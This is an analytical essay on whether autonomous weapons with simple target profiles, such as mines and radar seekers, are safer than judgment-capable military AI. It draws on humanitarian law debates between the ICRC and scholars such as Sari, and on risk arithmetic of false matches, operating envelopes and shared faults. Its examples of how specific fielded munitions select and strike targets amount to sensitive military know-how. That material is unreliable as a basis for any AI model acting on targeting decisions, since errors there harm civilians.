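# Are weapons with simple target profiles safer than military AI capable of judgment?

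## What the two kinds of weapon are, and what "safer" means

An autonomous weapon system selects and engages targets without further human intervention once a person has activated it. Landmines, naval mines and some missile-defense guns already work this way, and navies have laid mines for more than a century. Artificial intelligence (AI) could make possible another kind of autonomous weapon, which would interpret what is happening around a possible target and assess whether an attack would be lawful. Governments, soldiers, lawyers and engineers disagree about which kind endangers civilians more.

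A target profile is the set of sensor conditions under which a weapon applies force without a person assessing the particular target. In a weapon with a simple profile, those conditions are fixed, narrow and readable as a rule, such as "emits this type of radar signal". Those who prefer these weapons argue that a commander can foresee what they will do and keep them away from civilians. Their opponents reply that a fixed pattern cannot be used to tell a civilian from a fighter or to weigh expected harm, and that only a judgment-capable system, which interprets context and assesses whether an attack is permissible, could do either. Both sides appeal to international humanitarian law (IHL), the law governing conduct in armed conflict.

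### From sensor to force

Richard Moyes, of the British non-profit Article 36, described how such weapons work in a 2019 discussion paper on target profiles. Sensors produce data about the surroundings, a machine analyzes the data, and the weapon applies force at a particular time and place if the data meet certain conditions. Nobody intervenes between the sensing and the strike. The weapon may act only within an operating envelope, which limits the area, duration, surroundings and number of strikes.

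With guns, artillery shells and ordinary bombs, a commander judges that a target is at a particular place at a particular time and directs force there. The target can be anything, and the weapon needs no model of it. Bad intelligence or a mechanical fault can still put the shell in the wrong place, but a person chose the intended place and time. A weapon with a target profile instead applies force to whatever its sensors match to that profile, so its user does not know exactly when or where it will strike, or sometimes whether it will strike at all. Such weapons appeal to militaries because a commander can use them to attack something whose position nobody knows, or to close an area to it for weeks.

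Some guided missiles fall in between. For example, when an operator picks out one radar signal for a missile to home in on, Moyes puts the missile in a separate category because a person has specified the sensor input. If the operator specifies only a class of targets and the system selects among them, the system still counts as autonomous under the working characterization used by the Group of Governmental Experts, its chair said in September 2026, according to a United Nations transcript. The group drafted elements of a possible agreement under the UN's Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). States still dispute the definition, and it binds none of them, since the November review conference did not produce a mandate to negotiate a treaty (JURIST, *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons*, 2026).

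### The gap between a profile and its target

Moyes uses mines to show how a profile can differ from the intention behind it. A common anti-personnel mine is intended for enemy soldiers, but it explodes when more than about 10 kg presses on it. Let P be the set of things that match the profile and T the set of intended targets. An enemy soldier on foot belongs to both, while farmers, cattle, cars and most two-year-olds belong only to P.

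With a fuze set at about 150 kg, the mine becomes an anti-vehicle mine. P shrinks, because far fewer things press that hard, and T is now military vehicles. Buses and tractors still match. Some people do too, because the fuze responds to force, and a moving body exerts more force than its resting weight. Moyes cites Loughborough University research, published by the campaign group Landmine Action in 2001, which found that a skipping child can exceed 150 kg. *Target profiles and labels* (Minor, Moyes and Sohrabi, 2021) gives fuze settings of 5 or 10 kg for anti-personnel mines and as little as 30 to 50 kg for anti-vehicle mines, which is less than most adults weigh.

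A false match occurs when something that is not a lawful target meets the target profile. False matches include the parts of P that lie outside T and a few cases inside T. For example, a wounded soldier who has stopped fighting is still the type of target the designer had in mind and still matches a profile based on weight, but the law now protects him.

The number of false matches depends on the envelope as much as on the profile, since only things that enter the envelope can set the weapon off. Civilians may never step on a mine with a 10 kg fuze behind a guarded fence, but they will if it is on a footpath. Mines on footpaths have done enough harm that most states agreed to ban the anti-personnel kind in 1997. Moyes gives the example of a weapon that seeks the heat of vehicle engines. If its area contains five military and fifteen civilian vehicles, and it is equally likely to find any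 of them, a single shot has a one in four chance of hitting a military vehicle. In a desert that holds only an armored column, the same weapon has no civilian vehicle to hit.

Designers can also narrow the profile. A system that recognizes the acoustic signatures of individual enemy ships will match little else. But it will miss an intended target whose signature has drifted from the stored one, and a very narrow profile has few uses.

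### The range of weapons

Target profiles run from a single threshold to something that would hardly deserve the name "profile".

| Type of weapon | What leads to a strike | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Pressure-fuzed mine | Weight above a threshold | In service |
| Signature-seeking weapons: sensor-fuzed anti-armor munitions, some torpedoes, missile-defense guns, some loitering munitions | A heat shape, a sound, a radar emission, or the speed and direction of an incoming object | In service |
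| Weapon with a trained image classifier | Enough resemblance to examples in the training data | Classifiers are in military use, in software that suggests targets and in the guidance of some drones; how often a weapon strikes on a classifier's output alone is much harder to establish |
| Judgment-capable weapon | An assessment of context and lawfulness | Proposals and research prototypes; no armed force is publicly known to field one |

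(A loitering munition is an expendable armed drone that circles an area until it or its operator finds a target.)

The biggest change in the table comes at the classifier. An engineer can write down a pressure threshold or a radar frequency, and a commander can ask what else in the area would match it. A trained classifier's condition is never written down because it comes from the training examples, and, as Article 36 points out, the images that produce false matches may not resemble the target in any way a person would notice. The mine, at the far end of the table, has the most readable rule but one of the broadest sets of matches. The case for simple weapons therefore requires showing that their rules are narrow as well as readable.

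Between pattern and judgment is a target profile with exceptions, such as one that tells a weapon to strike a certain heat shape unless a medical emblem is near it. Moyes is wary of these. Ambulances do not all look alike, and the law presumes that people and objects are civilian, whereas an exception list protects only those that display the right marking. Commanders might also attack more often because they trust the exceptions to work. He finds the idea manageable in confined settings, such as a ship's missile defense that stops firing when an aircraft's radar signature is about to cross its line of fire. He suggests prohibiting profiles that change after activation, because a commander's legal judgment would then concern a profile the weapon no longer uses.

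A weapon's autonomy is not a measure of its intelligence. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organization that promotes IHL, defines autonomous weapons by what happens after activation. The ICRC's 2025 position paper, *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, says that they can be rudimentary or complex and need not use AI, and it counts landmines, which are crude, among them. A decision-support system can contain far more advanced AI than a mine, but it is not an autonomous weapon because it only recommends or ranks targets for people and does not itself apply force.

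### The three rules

Distinction is the duty to attack only military objectives and fighters, never civilians or civilian objects. A civilian who takes a direct part in hostilities loses this protection for as long as the participation lasts, and a soldier who surrenders or collapses from wounds gains it, sometimes within seconds. Intent can matter too, even when two acts would look the same on camera. In an example from the ICRC, a civilian who steals weapons from a military base to sell them remains protected, while one who steals them to help the enemy does not.

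Under the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, an object is a military objective if it makes an effective contribution to military action by its nature, location, purpose or use, and if destroying, capturing or neutralizing it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. Warships, missiles and military radars are military objectives by nature because they are military in themselves. An ordinary object can become one through its use or purpose, meaning what someone is doing with it or intends to do with it. Examples are a truck carrying ammunition and a bridge that enemy troops are about to cross. An object can lose this status as quickly as it gained it. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers and then returns to its normal route. A weapon that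 correctly recognized the bus an hour later would hit a civilian object. The case for simple target profiles is therefore strongest for objectives by nature, where using a signature as a proxy for legal status is much less risky.

Proportionality is the ban on attacks whose expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the expected military advantage. The test depends on what the attacker could reasonably expect before the attack, including foreseeable indirect harm such as the effects of losing a power supply. Civilian harm and military advantage have no common unit. Even an attack on a purely military target can be disproportionate. An air-defense radar on open ground and an identical one beside a hospital emit the same signal, so both meet the same target profile, but an attack on the one beside the hospital may be unlawful.

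Precautions in attack are the feasible steps an attacker must take to verify targets and reduce civilian harm. They include choosing weapons and methods that reduce that harm, giving effective warning where circumstances permit, picking the target less dangerous to civilians when two offer a similar military advantage, and calling off an attack if the target turns out to be civilian or the harm excessive. "Feasible" means practically possible in the circumstances, including military needs. An operator can switch off a supervised missile-defense gun but not a buried pressure mine.

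### Five meanings of "safer"

People who call one weapon safer than another often have different measures of safety in mind, and a weapon can do well on one measure and badly on another.

The narrowest meaning of "safer" is a lower rate of wrongful strikes per engagement, which is how often the weapon hits something it should not have when it fires. Laboratory tests and manufacturers' figures tend to cover this rate. As the heat-seeking example showed, the rate depends on where the weapon is used as well as on the weapon itself, so a figure from a test range may not hold in a town.

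Total civilian harm also depends on the number of strikes and the harm each one does. If a force makes N strikes, a share w of them wrongful, and the average civilian harm is a for a wrongful strike and b for a lawful one, the total is N × (w × a + (1 − w) × b). A more accurate weapon can do more harm if commanders use it more often. For example, a weapon that errs in 5 percent of 100 strikes produces five wrongful strikes, while one that errs in 2 percent of 1,000 produces twenty. Warhead size affects both a and b. Minor and colleagues mention a guided 2,000-pound bomb, which can hit the right building and still destroy everything in it.

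Others use "safer" to mean that the user can foresee what the weapon will do. Foreseeability helps a commander confine a weapon, but a predictable weapon can still do serious harm, since anyone can foresee what a mine on a school path will do. People also disagree about what predictability means. States in the expert group repeatedly considered requiring autonomous weapons to be "adequately predictable" but failed to agree on the phrase, according to the abstract of a paper by the legal scholar Rain Liivoja, in Legal Theory Blog's *Liivoja on Predictability in the Governance of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). Liivoja finds several competing conceptions of predictability in use.

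Safety also depends on how bad the worst case is, which can differ greatly between two weapons with the same average harm. It is worse when a weapon can make more strikes before anyone intervenes, when each strike is more powerful, and when more copies in the field share a flaw. A single-shot munition can do only limited damage in any one launch even if it errs often, while a large swarm may be able to do much more even if it rarely errs.

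Finally, a safer weapon is harder to misuse. An enemy may spoof its sensors or hack its software, and its owner may deliberately turn it on civilians. The ICRC warns that armed groups and criminals could acquire or modify autonomous weapons that target people. Neither kind of weapon is obviously harder to misuse. One with a simple target profile has less software to attack, but an enemy who learns the profile can imitate the signal that triggers it. A more capable system might refuse to attack a plainly unlawful target, provided that nobody has removed its ability to refuse.

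### What to compare with what

"Safer" also depends on what a weapon is compared with. The debate compares simple-profile weapons with judgment-capable systems, and each of these with human decisions. A judgment-capable system might do better than a heat-seeking munition in a crowded town and still do worse than a trained soldier with time to look.

A fair comparison also needs both kinds of weapon to be doing the same task, and the available record seldom allows that. The ICRC reports that militaries typically use autonomous weapons only against missiles, radars and warships, mostly where there are no civilians and nearly always with an operator watching who can intervene. Mines are the main exception. If the other weapons have harmed few civilians, that is partly because of where they were used and who was watching. Proposals for judgment-capable systems often concern the places where simple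 weapons would be least suitable.

Several kinds of evidence bear on these comparisons. Legal analysis establishes which judgments an attack requires, but not whether any machine can make them. Risk theory predicts how errors add up and spread, given assumed error rates. Prototypes show that a mechanism can be built, and controlled tests measure how well machines and people judge the cases the testers chose. Field records and accident reports come from real combat, but their counts of how often nothing went wrong are patchy. Expert testimony covers systems and operations that outsiders cannot inspect, but it comes from people with positions to defend.

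## Legal analysis: which judgments the law requires and when they must be made

A rifleman judges a target and fires within moments, but hours can pass between the activation of an autonomous weapon and its strike. Both sides of the legal debate accept that the rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions still apply. They disagree about whether people must finish every legal assessment before activation, or whether some assessments are required only after the weapon detects a possible target. If people must finish them all beforehand, the law favors weapons whose behavior is easy to foresee. If some are required later, either a person or the weapon must be able to make them.

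### Settling everything before launch

The ICRC argues for advance assessment in a position paper published in October 2025 and since updated. It starts from the premise that machines can carry out technical tasks, but people must determine whether an attack is lawful and remain accountable for that determination. Additional Protocol I expressly addresses some precautions to "those who plan or decide upon an attack".

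The user does not know what will trigger a strike, and nobody intervenes after activation, so any human assessment has to come beforehand. The ICRC therefore treats each engagement as an attack that begins at activation. It cites the CCW's 1996 protocol on mines, which applies several rules on attacks from the moment soldiers lay a mine. The ICRC acknowledges that lawyers disagree about when an attack begins, and much of its argument depends on placing that moment at activation.

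On this view, the user has to assess every strike the weapon could make, whoever or whatever triggers it. The assessment has to cover the whole area and the whole time the weapon is active, allowing for reasonably foreseeable changes. Suppose a weapon would probably hit nine tanks and a bus. If the user could expect the bus to trigger a strike, activating the weapon there would be an indiscriminate attack, even though the weapon would be right 90 percent of the time.

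A user can make such an assessment only if the possible outcomes are few, so the ICRC proposes limits that keep them few. It would restrict targets to military objectives by nature, because their legal status will probably not change between activation and strike. It would allow use only where civilians and civilian objects are absent, and would limit how long the weapon operates, over what area and how many times it strikes. Where feasible, a person should supervise the weapon and be able to switch it off. The ICRC would prohibit weapons that target people, whose status can change within seconds. It would also prohibit weapons whose effects a user cannot understand, predict and explain, and it names systems that incorporate machine learning as likely examples.

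This reasoning favors weapons with simple target profiles because their rules are readable, but only when their use is tightly restricted. Mines also have readable rules, but they are used with fewer restrictions, and the ICRC considers the consequences unacceptable.

Generalized profiles poorly fit objects that become targets through their use or purpose, partly because an object's legal status can change while its signature stays the same. For example, a bus may carry soldiers and then return to its regular route. Purpose is even harder to capture in a profile because it depends on what the enemy intends, and nobody can list every clue to intention.

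Weapons with simple target profiles may also strike civilian objects that resemble their targets. A merchant ship is unlikely to trigger a weapon set for the sonar signature of one type of enemy submarine. But a weapon meant for utility trucks that soldiers have taken over could easily strike similar trucks full of fleeing civilians. Better recognition might reduce such mistakes, but it would do little to prevent those caused by a change in a truck's legal status unless the weapon could also determine how the truck was being used.

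### Verifying the object that the weapon actually strikes

Aurel Sari, a professor of international law at the University of Exeter, replies in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) that the ICRC has chosen the wrong moment. He concentrates on one precaution, the duty in Article 57 of Additional Protocol I to do everything feasible to verify that "the objectives to be attacked" are military objectives. He divides this duty into four steps: the attacker gathers information, assesses its reliability, decides whether the law classes the possible target as a military objective (legal characterization), and confirms that the thing about to be struck is the one examined in the earlier steps (individuation).

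Sari replies that the duty attaches to the particular object. Someone can know that mobile rocket launchers are military objectives without knowing whether the shape on a sensor is a launcher or a lorry. He cites court judgments as well as the treaty's wording. In the case of Dragomir Milošević, a Bosnian Serb commander, appeal judges held that the character of a zone was not enough to make attacks there lawful, and they required a case-by-case distinction. Under NATO's targeting procedure, too, headquarters staff validate a target from a file, sometimes weeks ahead, but the unit that attacks must still identify the actual object before it fires.

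At activation there is no object to verify yet, so Sari concludes that nobody can complete verification then. This leaves the ICRC with a dilemma. If only people may make the legal determinations, every autonomous weapon is unlawful, because verification cannot be completed until after the last human involvement. That would include the missile-defense guns that the ICRC does not propose to ban. The alternative is to accept that machines may perform at least part of the duty to verify.

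The ICRC could answer that the user settles the legal question when activating the weapon, by making sure that anything able to match the profile would be a lawful target, and that matching is then purely technical. Sari objects that gathering sensor data and testing it against a required confidence level are parts of verification. For a radar-seeking weapon used over empty country, the two accounts seem to describe the same events in different words. The difference matters more for targets whose status someone has to judge case by case.

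The accounts also differ over how much the law requires. The ICRC says users must ensure that every possible strike complies with the law. When states negotiated Article 57 in the 1970s, they considered a duty to "ensure" that targets were military objectives but rejected it as unrealistic and chose "everything feasible" instead. Sari therefore treats verification as a duty of effort, which an attacker can fulfill even if the target turns out not to be a military objective.

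Sari considers two configurations modeled on Israeli weapons. The Harpy, a loitering munition, compares radar emissions in a set area with a library of hostile signatures and dives on a match. According to its manufacturer, it breaks off the attack if the radar stops emitting. The SPICE-250 is a guided bomb with image recognition. In standard use, the pilot assigns each bomb a target, so Sari's version is partly hypothetical. In his version, the bomb searches an area for mobile air defenses and self-propelled artillery whose positions are unknown, then chooses among the vehicles it finds.

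| Part of verification | Radar seeker, modeled on the Harpy | Image-matching weapon, modeled on the SPICE-250 |
|---|---|---|
| Information gathering | People compile the signature library; the weapon senses emissions in its area | People construct the target profiles; the weapon searches the area and detects candidates |
| Reliability assessment | People set the required certainty; the weapon tests each signal against it | People set the required certainty; the weapon tests each candidate against learned features |
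| Legal characterization | People, before launch | People, before launch, for both classes of target |
| Individuation | The weapon, which strikes as soon as it confirms a match | The weapon, which also ranks the candidates, tracks the chosen one and confirms the match before striking |

The image-matching weapon does more of the target identification than the Harpy and can fail in more ways. Hostile radar emissions define the Harpy's target class, whereas learned visual features are only proxies for the legally relevant facts. The image-matching weapon must also keep track of the right vehicle between detection and strike. Sari notes that if it adjusted its own features or thresholds during operation, it would be harder to distinguish applying a legal category from changing one. Still, people make the legal characterization before launch in both of his examples. Neither weapon is capable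 of judgment, and the more advanced one is a trained classifier.

### More capable weapons or narrower ones

Sari finds nothing in Article 57 that reserves verification to humans, which removes a legal objection to capable machines but doesn't show that any machine is good enough. In his view, a system could perform all four parts if it reached the required certainty and the military benefit of relying on it outweighed any likely humanitarian harm. But where people can feasibly verify a target with more confidence than the machine can, the duty to do everything feasible requires them to take part, other things being equal.

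Some duties arise only after the weapon has found its target, and Sari sees three ways to meet them. First, the weapon can send what it senses to a person who decides, which slows the attack. Second, it can make the assessment itself. Sari reports near-universal agreement that AI cannot yet assess proportionality, but the works he cites date from 2016 to 2024 and are weak evidence about the models of late 2026. Third, the weapon can break off the attack whenever it detects a risk to civilians. This is less technically demanding but rules out many attacks, and avoiding all harm to civilian property would be harder than avoiding harm to people.

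A weapon that breaks off in this way could keep a narrow rule for attacking and use its extra capability only to stop. Until someone shows that a machine can make the harder assessments, Sari's argument seems to favor either this design or keeping a person in contact with the weapon over a communications link. It does not support sending a simple weapon into a town based on an assessment made hours before.

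### A truck that carries ammunition for two hours

Suppose an army hires a civilian truck for a two-hour ammunition run, and the truck then goes back to delivering vegetables. A weapon that targets this type of truck is active in the area for twelve hours and is equally likely to come across the truck at any time. Even if it recognizes the truck perfectly, it will hit a civilian object five times in six.

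According to the ICRC, the user must know when activating the weapon that every truck that matches its target profile will be a military objective when the weapon strikes. That might be true for an hour on a closed military road, but it is almost never true on ordinary roads, which is why the ICRC thinks autonomous weapons should never be used against such targets.

On Sari's account, people could decide before launch that trucks carrying ammunition are lawful targets, but the weapon would then have to establish that a particular truck is carrying ammunition when it attacks. The truck's shape cannot show that. A system that observed soldiers loading the truck and tracked it without interruption would have good evidence, but would need to start again if it lost track of the truck. The judgment therefore depends on observation at least as much as on reasoning, and a simple tracker that observed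 the loading could do better than a sophisticated system that detects only a closed tarpaulin. A person watching drone video could make the same judgment, and Sari's reading requires that a person do so where this is feasible and more reliable.

The legal presumption of civilian status does not by itself determine whether a machine can lawfully select targets. Sari argues that a system gives effect to the presumption if it holds fire whenever its confidence falls below a suitable level. But that confidence must be about whether the target is civilian. A classifier may be 98 percent confident that an object is a truck but have no information about its cargo, which can determine whether the truck is a lawful target.

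The weapon would also need current information about the wider battle, because a target must offer a definite military advantage at the time of attack. Marco Sassòli (2014), in *Autonomous Weapons and International Humanitarian Law*, concluded that an autonomous system would need constant updates on military advantage to identify military objectives and apply proportionality. A fixed target profile cannot incorporate these updates, so if the advantage disappears, a person has to recall a simple weapon or let its operating time run out.

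### A soldier who surrenders after launch

An enemy soldier who is a lawful target when a weapon takes off may put down his rifle and raise his hands twenty minutes later. The ICRC points out that, to a sensor, this may look much like a soldier about to shoulder a weapon and fire. No single gesture has an agreed meaning either. Canada and the United States, among others, take a white flag as a wish to negotiate, while Belgium and France take it as surrender. Wounded soldiers are even harder to recognize, since they may lie unconscious, gesture incoherently or move toward enemy lines to seek help.

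Other weapons also cannot respond to a surrender after launch, but they usually strike sooner. A gunner cannot recall a shell in flight, and the law requires calling off an attack only when that is feasible. But if a munition loiters for hours near enemy troops, its user can easily foresee that someone may surrender during those hours. The ICRC concludes that it is hard to imagine realistic combat in which autonomous weapons could target people without a significant risk of violating humanitarian law.

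Sari's division of labor fits this case poorly because people complete the soldier's legal characterization before launch in both of his configurations. If verification continues until the strike, someone or something has to notice the surrender and change that characterization. A person watching by video could do this, and perhaps a judgment-capable system could, but a weapon that strikes anything with a human shape and a rifle could not. Surrender is therefore the strongest legal reason to want more capable systems, unless armed forces keep autonomous weapons away from people, as the ICRC prefers.

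Under the ICRC's reasoning, a weapon's ability to recognize surrender has some legal weight. The ICRC says that using anti-personnel weapons that cannot recognize a clear surrender may, depending on the circumstances, amount to denial of quarter, which is fighting on the basis that there shall be no survivors. The risk is greatest with swarms. An anti-personnel weapon that could recognize surrender would avoid that objection, though the ICRC would still want it prohibited. Targeting only objects does not avoid the problem completely, since a tank crew can surrender while still inside the tank.

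### Can the envelope settle proportionality?

Proportionality is an open standard, with no formula for weighing expected civilian harm against expected military advantage. The user of an autonomous weapon may not know either quantity if the target and location of the strike are still undetermined.

A restricted envelope can sometimes make the comparison unnecessary. If the user can show that no strike in the area could cause more than negligible civilian harm, H is close to zero and the user need not know A precisely, provided that each target is a real military objective. A radar seeker used over an empty desert could meet this test, but one used over a city could not, because a radar there may stand beside a hospital.

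This solution works only while the facts behind it stay true. Refugees may cross the desert on the third day, or the military advantage may disappear. The ICRC accepts that when loitering weapons attack several radars as part of one air operation, the user may judge the advantage of each strike in light of the whole operation. If the commander cancels the operation while the weapons are still circling, much of that advantage may be lost. The legal case for a simple weapon therefore depends partly on short missions and a working recall switch.

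Sari argues that the proportionality rule does not apply until the weapon has chosen a specific target, so nobody can satisfy it at activation. He quotes another legal scholar, Daniele Amoroso, who considers a calculation made at the planning stage sufficient only for weapons that cannot loiter and that carry out preplanned attacks. This disagreement has little practical effect in the empty desert, where a fresh assessment would give the same answer. It matters much more where civilians may be near, and there either a person or machine has to reassess the harm or the weapon has to break off the attack.

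Teaching a machine to reassess proportionality raises a problem beyond sensing. *Autonomy and Precautions in the Law of Armed Conflict* (Jensen 2020) quotes the computer scientist Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who observes that the law's terms may be vague by design. Vagueness leaves room for context and lets others challenge a commander's decision afterwards. But a system that learns from labeled examples needs someone to label attacks as proportionate or not, and he doubts that precise labels can exist. This is a serious problem for training a system to copy one right answer, but less of a problem for a system that explains its reasons to a person, who then decides.

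The rules on precautions also cover the choice of weapon. The ICRC says the law may require an attacker to use a weapon that lets a person intervene before the strike, or that allows a warning to civilians, if doing so is feasible. It adds that a self-deactivation mechanism or an advanced sensor does not by itself satisfy the duty to take precautions. That applies to both sophisticated systems and mines with timers.

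### Must a person judge each strike?

The argument about timing reflects a wider dispute about whether IHL requires human judgment at each strike. Jensen argues that it does not, because Article 57 requires an analysis but leaves open who or what carries it out. He would ask for the best possible application of the law rather than the best that humans can manage. He also cites Paul Ney, then the Pentagon's general counsel, who said in 2019 that human control can be a useful means of applying the law but should not be an end in itself. The ICRC replies that decisions about status involve values and context that no formula can wholly capture. Jensen claims only that autonomous systems may, in the future, do the analysis as well as people or better.

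In 2013 Michael Schmitt, a scholar of the law of war, argued that a Human Rights Watch report against "killer robots" blurred the difference between weapons that are unlawful in themselves and lawful weapons used unlawfully. Under that distinction, a weapon that cannot recognize civilians might be lawful in open desert and unlawful in a town. Rebecca Crootof, in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Proportionality* (2015), likewise thought the crucial question was how to regulate the use of these weapons. The ICRC also separates weapons from uses, so the distinction alone does not refute its case. The distinction also leaves open whether a person must judge each strike within a permitted use.

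In a later textbook, which Sari quotes, Sassòli takes a middle position. He holds that the rules address human beings, but that planners may be far from the attack in time and place as long as they define its parameters and ensure the machine has the information to apply them. This condition is fairly easy to meet for a radar seeker but very hard for the ammunition truck, since the machine would need information about the cargo.

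The philosopher Peter Asaro argued in *On Banning Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2012) that the principles of international humanitarian law implicitly require human judgment. Eliav Lieblich and Eyal Benvenisti reach a similar conclusion in *The obligation to exercise discretion in warfare* (2016). They regard modern warfare as an exercise of executive power by states against individuals, and argue that basic principles of administrative law should govern it. Under those principles, an official who holds discretion must exercise it properly. Lieblich and Benvenisti conclude that autonomous weapons are unlawful because they cannot exercise discretion in this way.

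Against Asaro, Sari and Jensen find no rule in the text of the law requiring a human to perform each step. Sari notes that the French version of Article 57 uses words that need not refer to natural persons. Against Lieblich and Benvenisti, he observes that neither the ICRC nor most states accept that all autonomous weapons are unlawful. Lieblich and Benvenisti's premise is also a proposal, which they call novel, to apply administrative law to war. It is strongest when a weapon selects people and weakest when a ship's gun shoots down a missile.

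Maya Brehm, writing for Article 36 in 2019, objects to both of the main remedies proposed in this debate. The first is to clear an area so that a weapon can operate there. She objects that people who remain may have to prove that they are not targets, although the law puts that burden on the attacker. The second is to develop a system that can apply the law, which she says treats legal interpretation as a form of computation. Fencing off an area has a respectable precedent in the rules on minefields, and civilians inside the fence keep their legal protection. Even so, Brehm identifies a practical drawback of simple weapons, because legal protection does not help someone whom the sensor cannot recognize as a civilian.

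*Programmed to Obey* (2025) argues against autonomous weapons even if they follow the rules better than people do. The law permits attacks on legitimate targets but does not require them, and soldiers sometimes spare people they could lawfully kill. A commander could program a machine to hold fire more often than the law demands, but would then be deciding in advance when to show mercy. The objection applies to a mine at least as strongly as to a system capable of judgment.

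States have not resolved the dispute. The expert group's draft of June 2026 calls for a human "assessment of legal obligations". Sari thinks this could mean either that a person must make the assessment or that a person must be accountable for it.

### How certain an attacker must be

Even an agreed division of labor would not settle how sure the attacker must be that a target is lawful. In Sari's survey of national manuals, Britain spares a possible target if there is "substantial doubt", Norway asks whether the target is more likely than not to be lawful, and France and Spain require "reasonable certainty". The United States asks for an honest, good-faith belief. Sari thinks the required certainty varies with the military advantage and the danger of a mistake. An engineer cannot turn these phrases into one threshold for a sensor. Read literally, the Norwegian test would allow a strike at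 51 percent confidence, and few people would call a weapon safe if it were wrong in 49 percent of its strikes.

The law requires a radar seeker to identify its target with enough certainty before it dives, but only tests and combat records can establish whether it does so nine times in ten or 999 times in a thousand. Sari's account of the Harpy and the SPICE-250 relies heavily on their manufacturers' descriptions, and neither he nor the ICRC reports how often such weapons hit the wrong target.

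## Risk theory: false matches, shared faults and control of the weapon

The heat-seeking weapon in the earlier example would probably hit a civilian vehicle, because most of the vehicles in its area were civilian. Doctors have the same problem when they screen for a rare disease. Even if a test is right 95 percent of the time, most of the people it flags may be healthy, because healthy people far outnumber sick ones.

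### Counting true and false matches

Suppose an operating envelope contains T lawful targets and O other objects. A share h of the targets matches the weapon's profile, and so does a share f of the other objects (the false-match rate). If the weapon strikes everything that matches once, the share of its strikes that hit lawful targets is the number of true matches divided by the number of all matches:

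(T × h) / (T × h + O × f)

The table applies this to invented figures. Every row has 20 lawful targets, of which 95 percent match, so there are always 19 true matches. The district also contains 980 other objects, and the cleared sea area contains 2.

| Weapon and place | False-match rate | False matches | Share of strikes on lawful targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crude profile, district | 5% | 49 | 28% |
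| Crude profile, cleared sea area | 5% | 0.1 | 99.5% |
| Capable system, district | 0.5% | 4.9 | 79% |
| Capable system, district, unfamiliar conditions | 10% | 98 | 16% |

The first two rows describe the same weapon, and moving it out to sea raises its share of lawful strikes from 28 to 99.5 percent. In the district, the capable system does much better than the crude profile because its false-match rate is a tenth as high. O and f enter the formula only as a product, so halving the number of civilian objects helps exactly as much as halving the false-match rate. A force can therefore make a weapon safer either by improving its profile or by tightening its envelope.

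In crowded places, the profile must rarely match anything except lawful targets. For 99 percent of strikes in the district to hit lawful targets, it could match no more than about one in 5,000 of the other objects. Even that would not make every strike lawful, because the formula counts a strike on a radar beside a hospital as correct however many patients it kills.

An envelope fails when something enters it. If fishing boats raise the number of other objects in the sea area to 200, the crude profile produces 10 false matches and only 66 percent of its strikes are lawful. A patrol aircraft could see the boats coming, but that helps only if someone can still recall the weapon or switch it off. A learned profile, however, can fail while the area looks normal to the commander. Snow, smoke or a new paint scheme may make objects look unlike the training examples, and nobody may notice until the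 weapon has struck the wrong objects.

Neither weapon looks fit for the district. The crude weapon would strike 49 wrong objects there every time. The capable system would strike 5 in familiar conditions and 98 in unfamiliar ones, so on these figures it would do less harm on average unless conditions were unfamiliar in almost half of its missions. But the commander has to decide about the next mission, possibly without knowing whether conditions are familiar.

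### Damage done before anyone stops the weapon

The formula covers one pass through an area. In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016), Paul Scharre, a defense analyst at the Center for a New American Security, considers what happens when a weapon starts to fail and keeps operating. He compares autonomous weapons with weapons that need a person's approval for each target. He assumes that both work lawfully under most conditions and asks how much harm each could do before someone corrects it, which he calls its damage potential. This depends on warhead size, target type, engagement speed, the amount of ammunition, the weapon's reach and the delay before a person can step in.

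He illustrates this with radar-hunting weapons that could all use the same seeker. The American HARM missile flies for about four and a half minutes toward a radar whose position the crew knows or suspects. The Harpy searches a wide area for more than two and a half hours. If the seeker began to mistake civilian objects for radars, the Harpy would have far more time and space to find one, and its operators might be unable to recall it. Still, each Harpy can hit only one wrong target. A hypothetical autonomous drone with several missiles could stay up for 8 to 24 hours and keep attacking until it ran out of ammunition. If a person had to approve each of the drone's launches, that person might still approve the first mistaken one but could then refuse the next.

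All these weapons have the same simple target profile, so Scharre's argument isn't mainly about simplicity. By his measure, a drone with a readable targeting rule and eight missiles could be more dangerous than a sophisticated munition that can strike only once. A buried mine also does badly because, although it can explode only once, any error goes uncorrected until somebody clears the mine or it stops working.

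The number of weapons in use also matters. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a weapon makes one wrongful strike per 100 engagements. If a crew stops a single battery after 10 engagements, the expected number of wrongful strikes is 0.1. If 500 drones with the same software make 10 engagements each before anyone intervenes, the expected number is 50.

That difference comes entirely from the number of engagements, and 500 unrelated weapons with the same error rate would also average 50 wrongful engagements. Shared software changes how the errors are spread across campaigns. If each engagement carries an independent 1 percent risk, the total will almost always fall between 30 and 70. But suppose a hidden fault has no effect in 99 campaigns out of 100 and makes all 5,000 engagements wrongful in the other. The average is still 50 per campaign, but trials before deployment would probably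 miss the fault.

A person who can stop the weapons is most useful in that one bad campaign. If every drone had to wait for review after its first strike, the fault would cause 500 wrongful strikes instead of 5,000. When errors are scattered, stopping the drones prevents wrongful strikes only by preventing all strikes. Scharre adds that human mistakes tend to vary from person to person, so thousands of soldiers are very unlikely to make the same one at the same time. That seems right for errors of perception, though soldiers who receive the same false intelligence can all make the same mistake.

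### Simple weapons share faults too

Weapons can share faults without using machine learning. One wrong entry in a library of radar signatures would affect every munition that loads the library, and a factory that makes its fuze springs too weak can put the same defect in an entire minefield. Scharre describes eight F-22 fighters whose onboard computers all shut down when they crossed the international date line on their first deployment to the Pacific. The crossing was foreseeable, but testing had not revealed how the software would react to it.

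A weapon with a simple target profile can still be a very complicated machine. The rule for a missile-defense gun may fit in a sentence, but applying it takes radars, identification systems and a great deal of software. Scharre cites an error rate of 0.1 to 0.5 per 1,000 lines of code even after rigorous testing. The F-35 fighter has more than 20 million lines, so even the lower rate would leave about 2,000 errors. NASA got the space shuttle's code down to zero errors, but that code had only about 500,000 lines, and teams of engineers worked through them.

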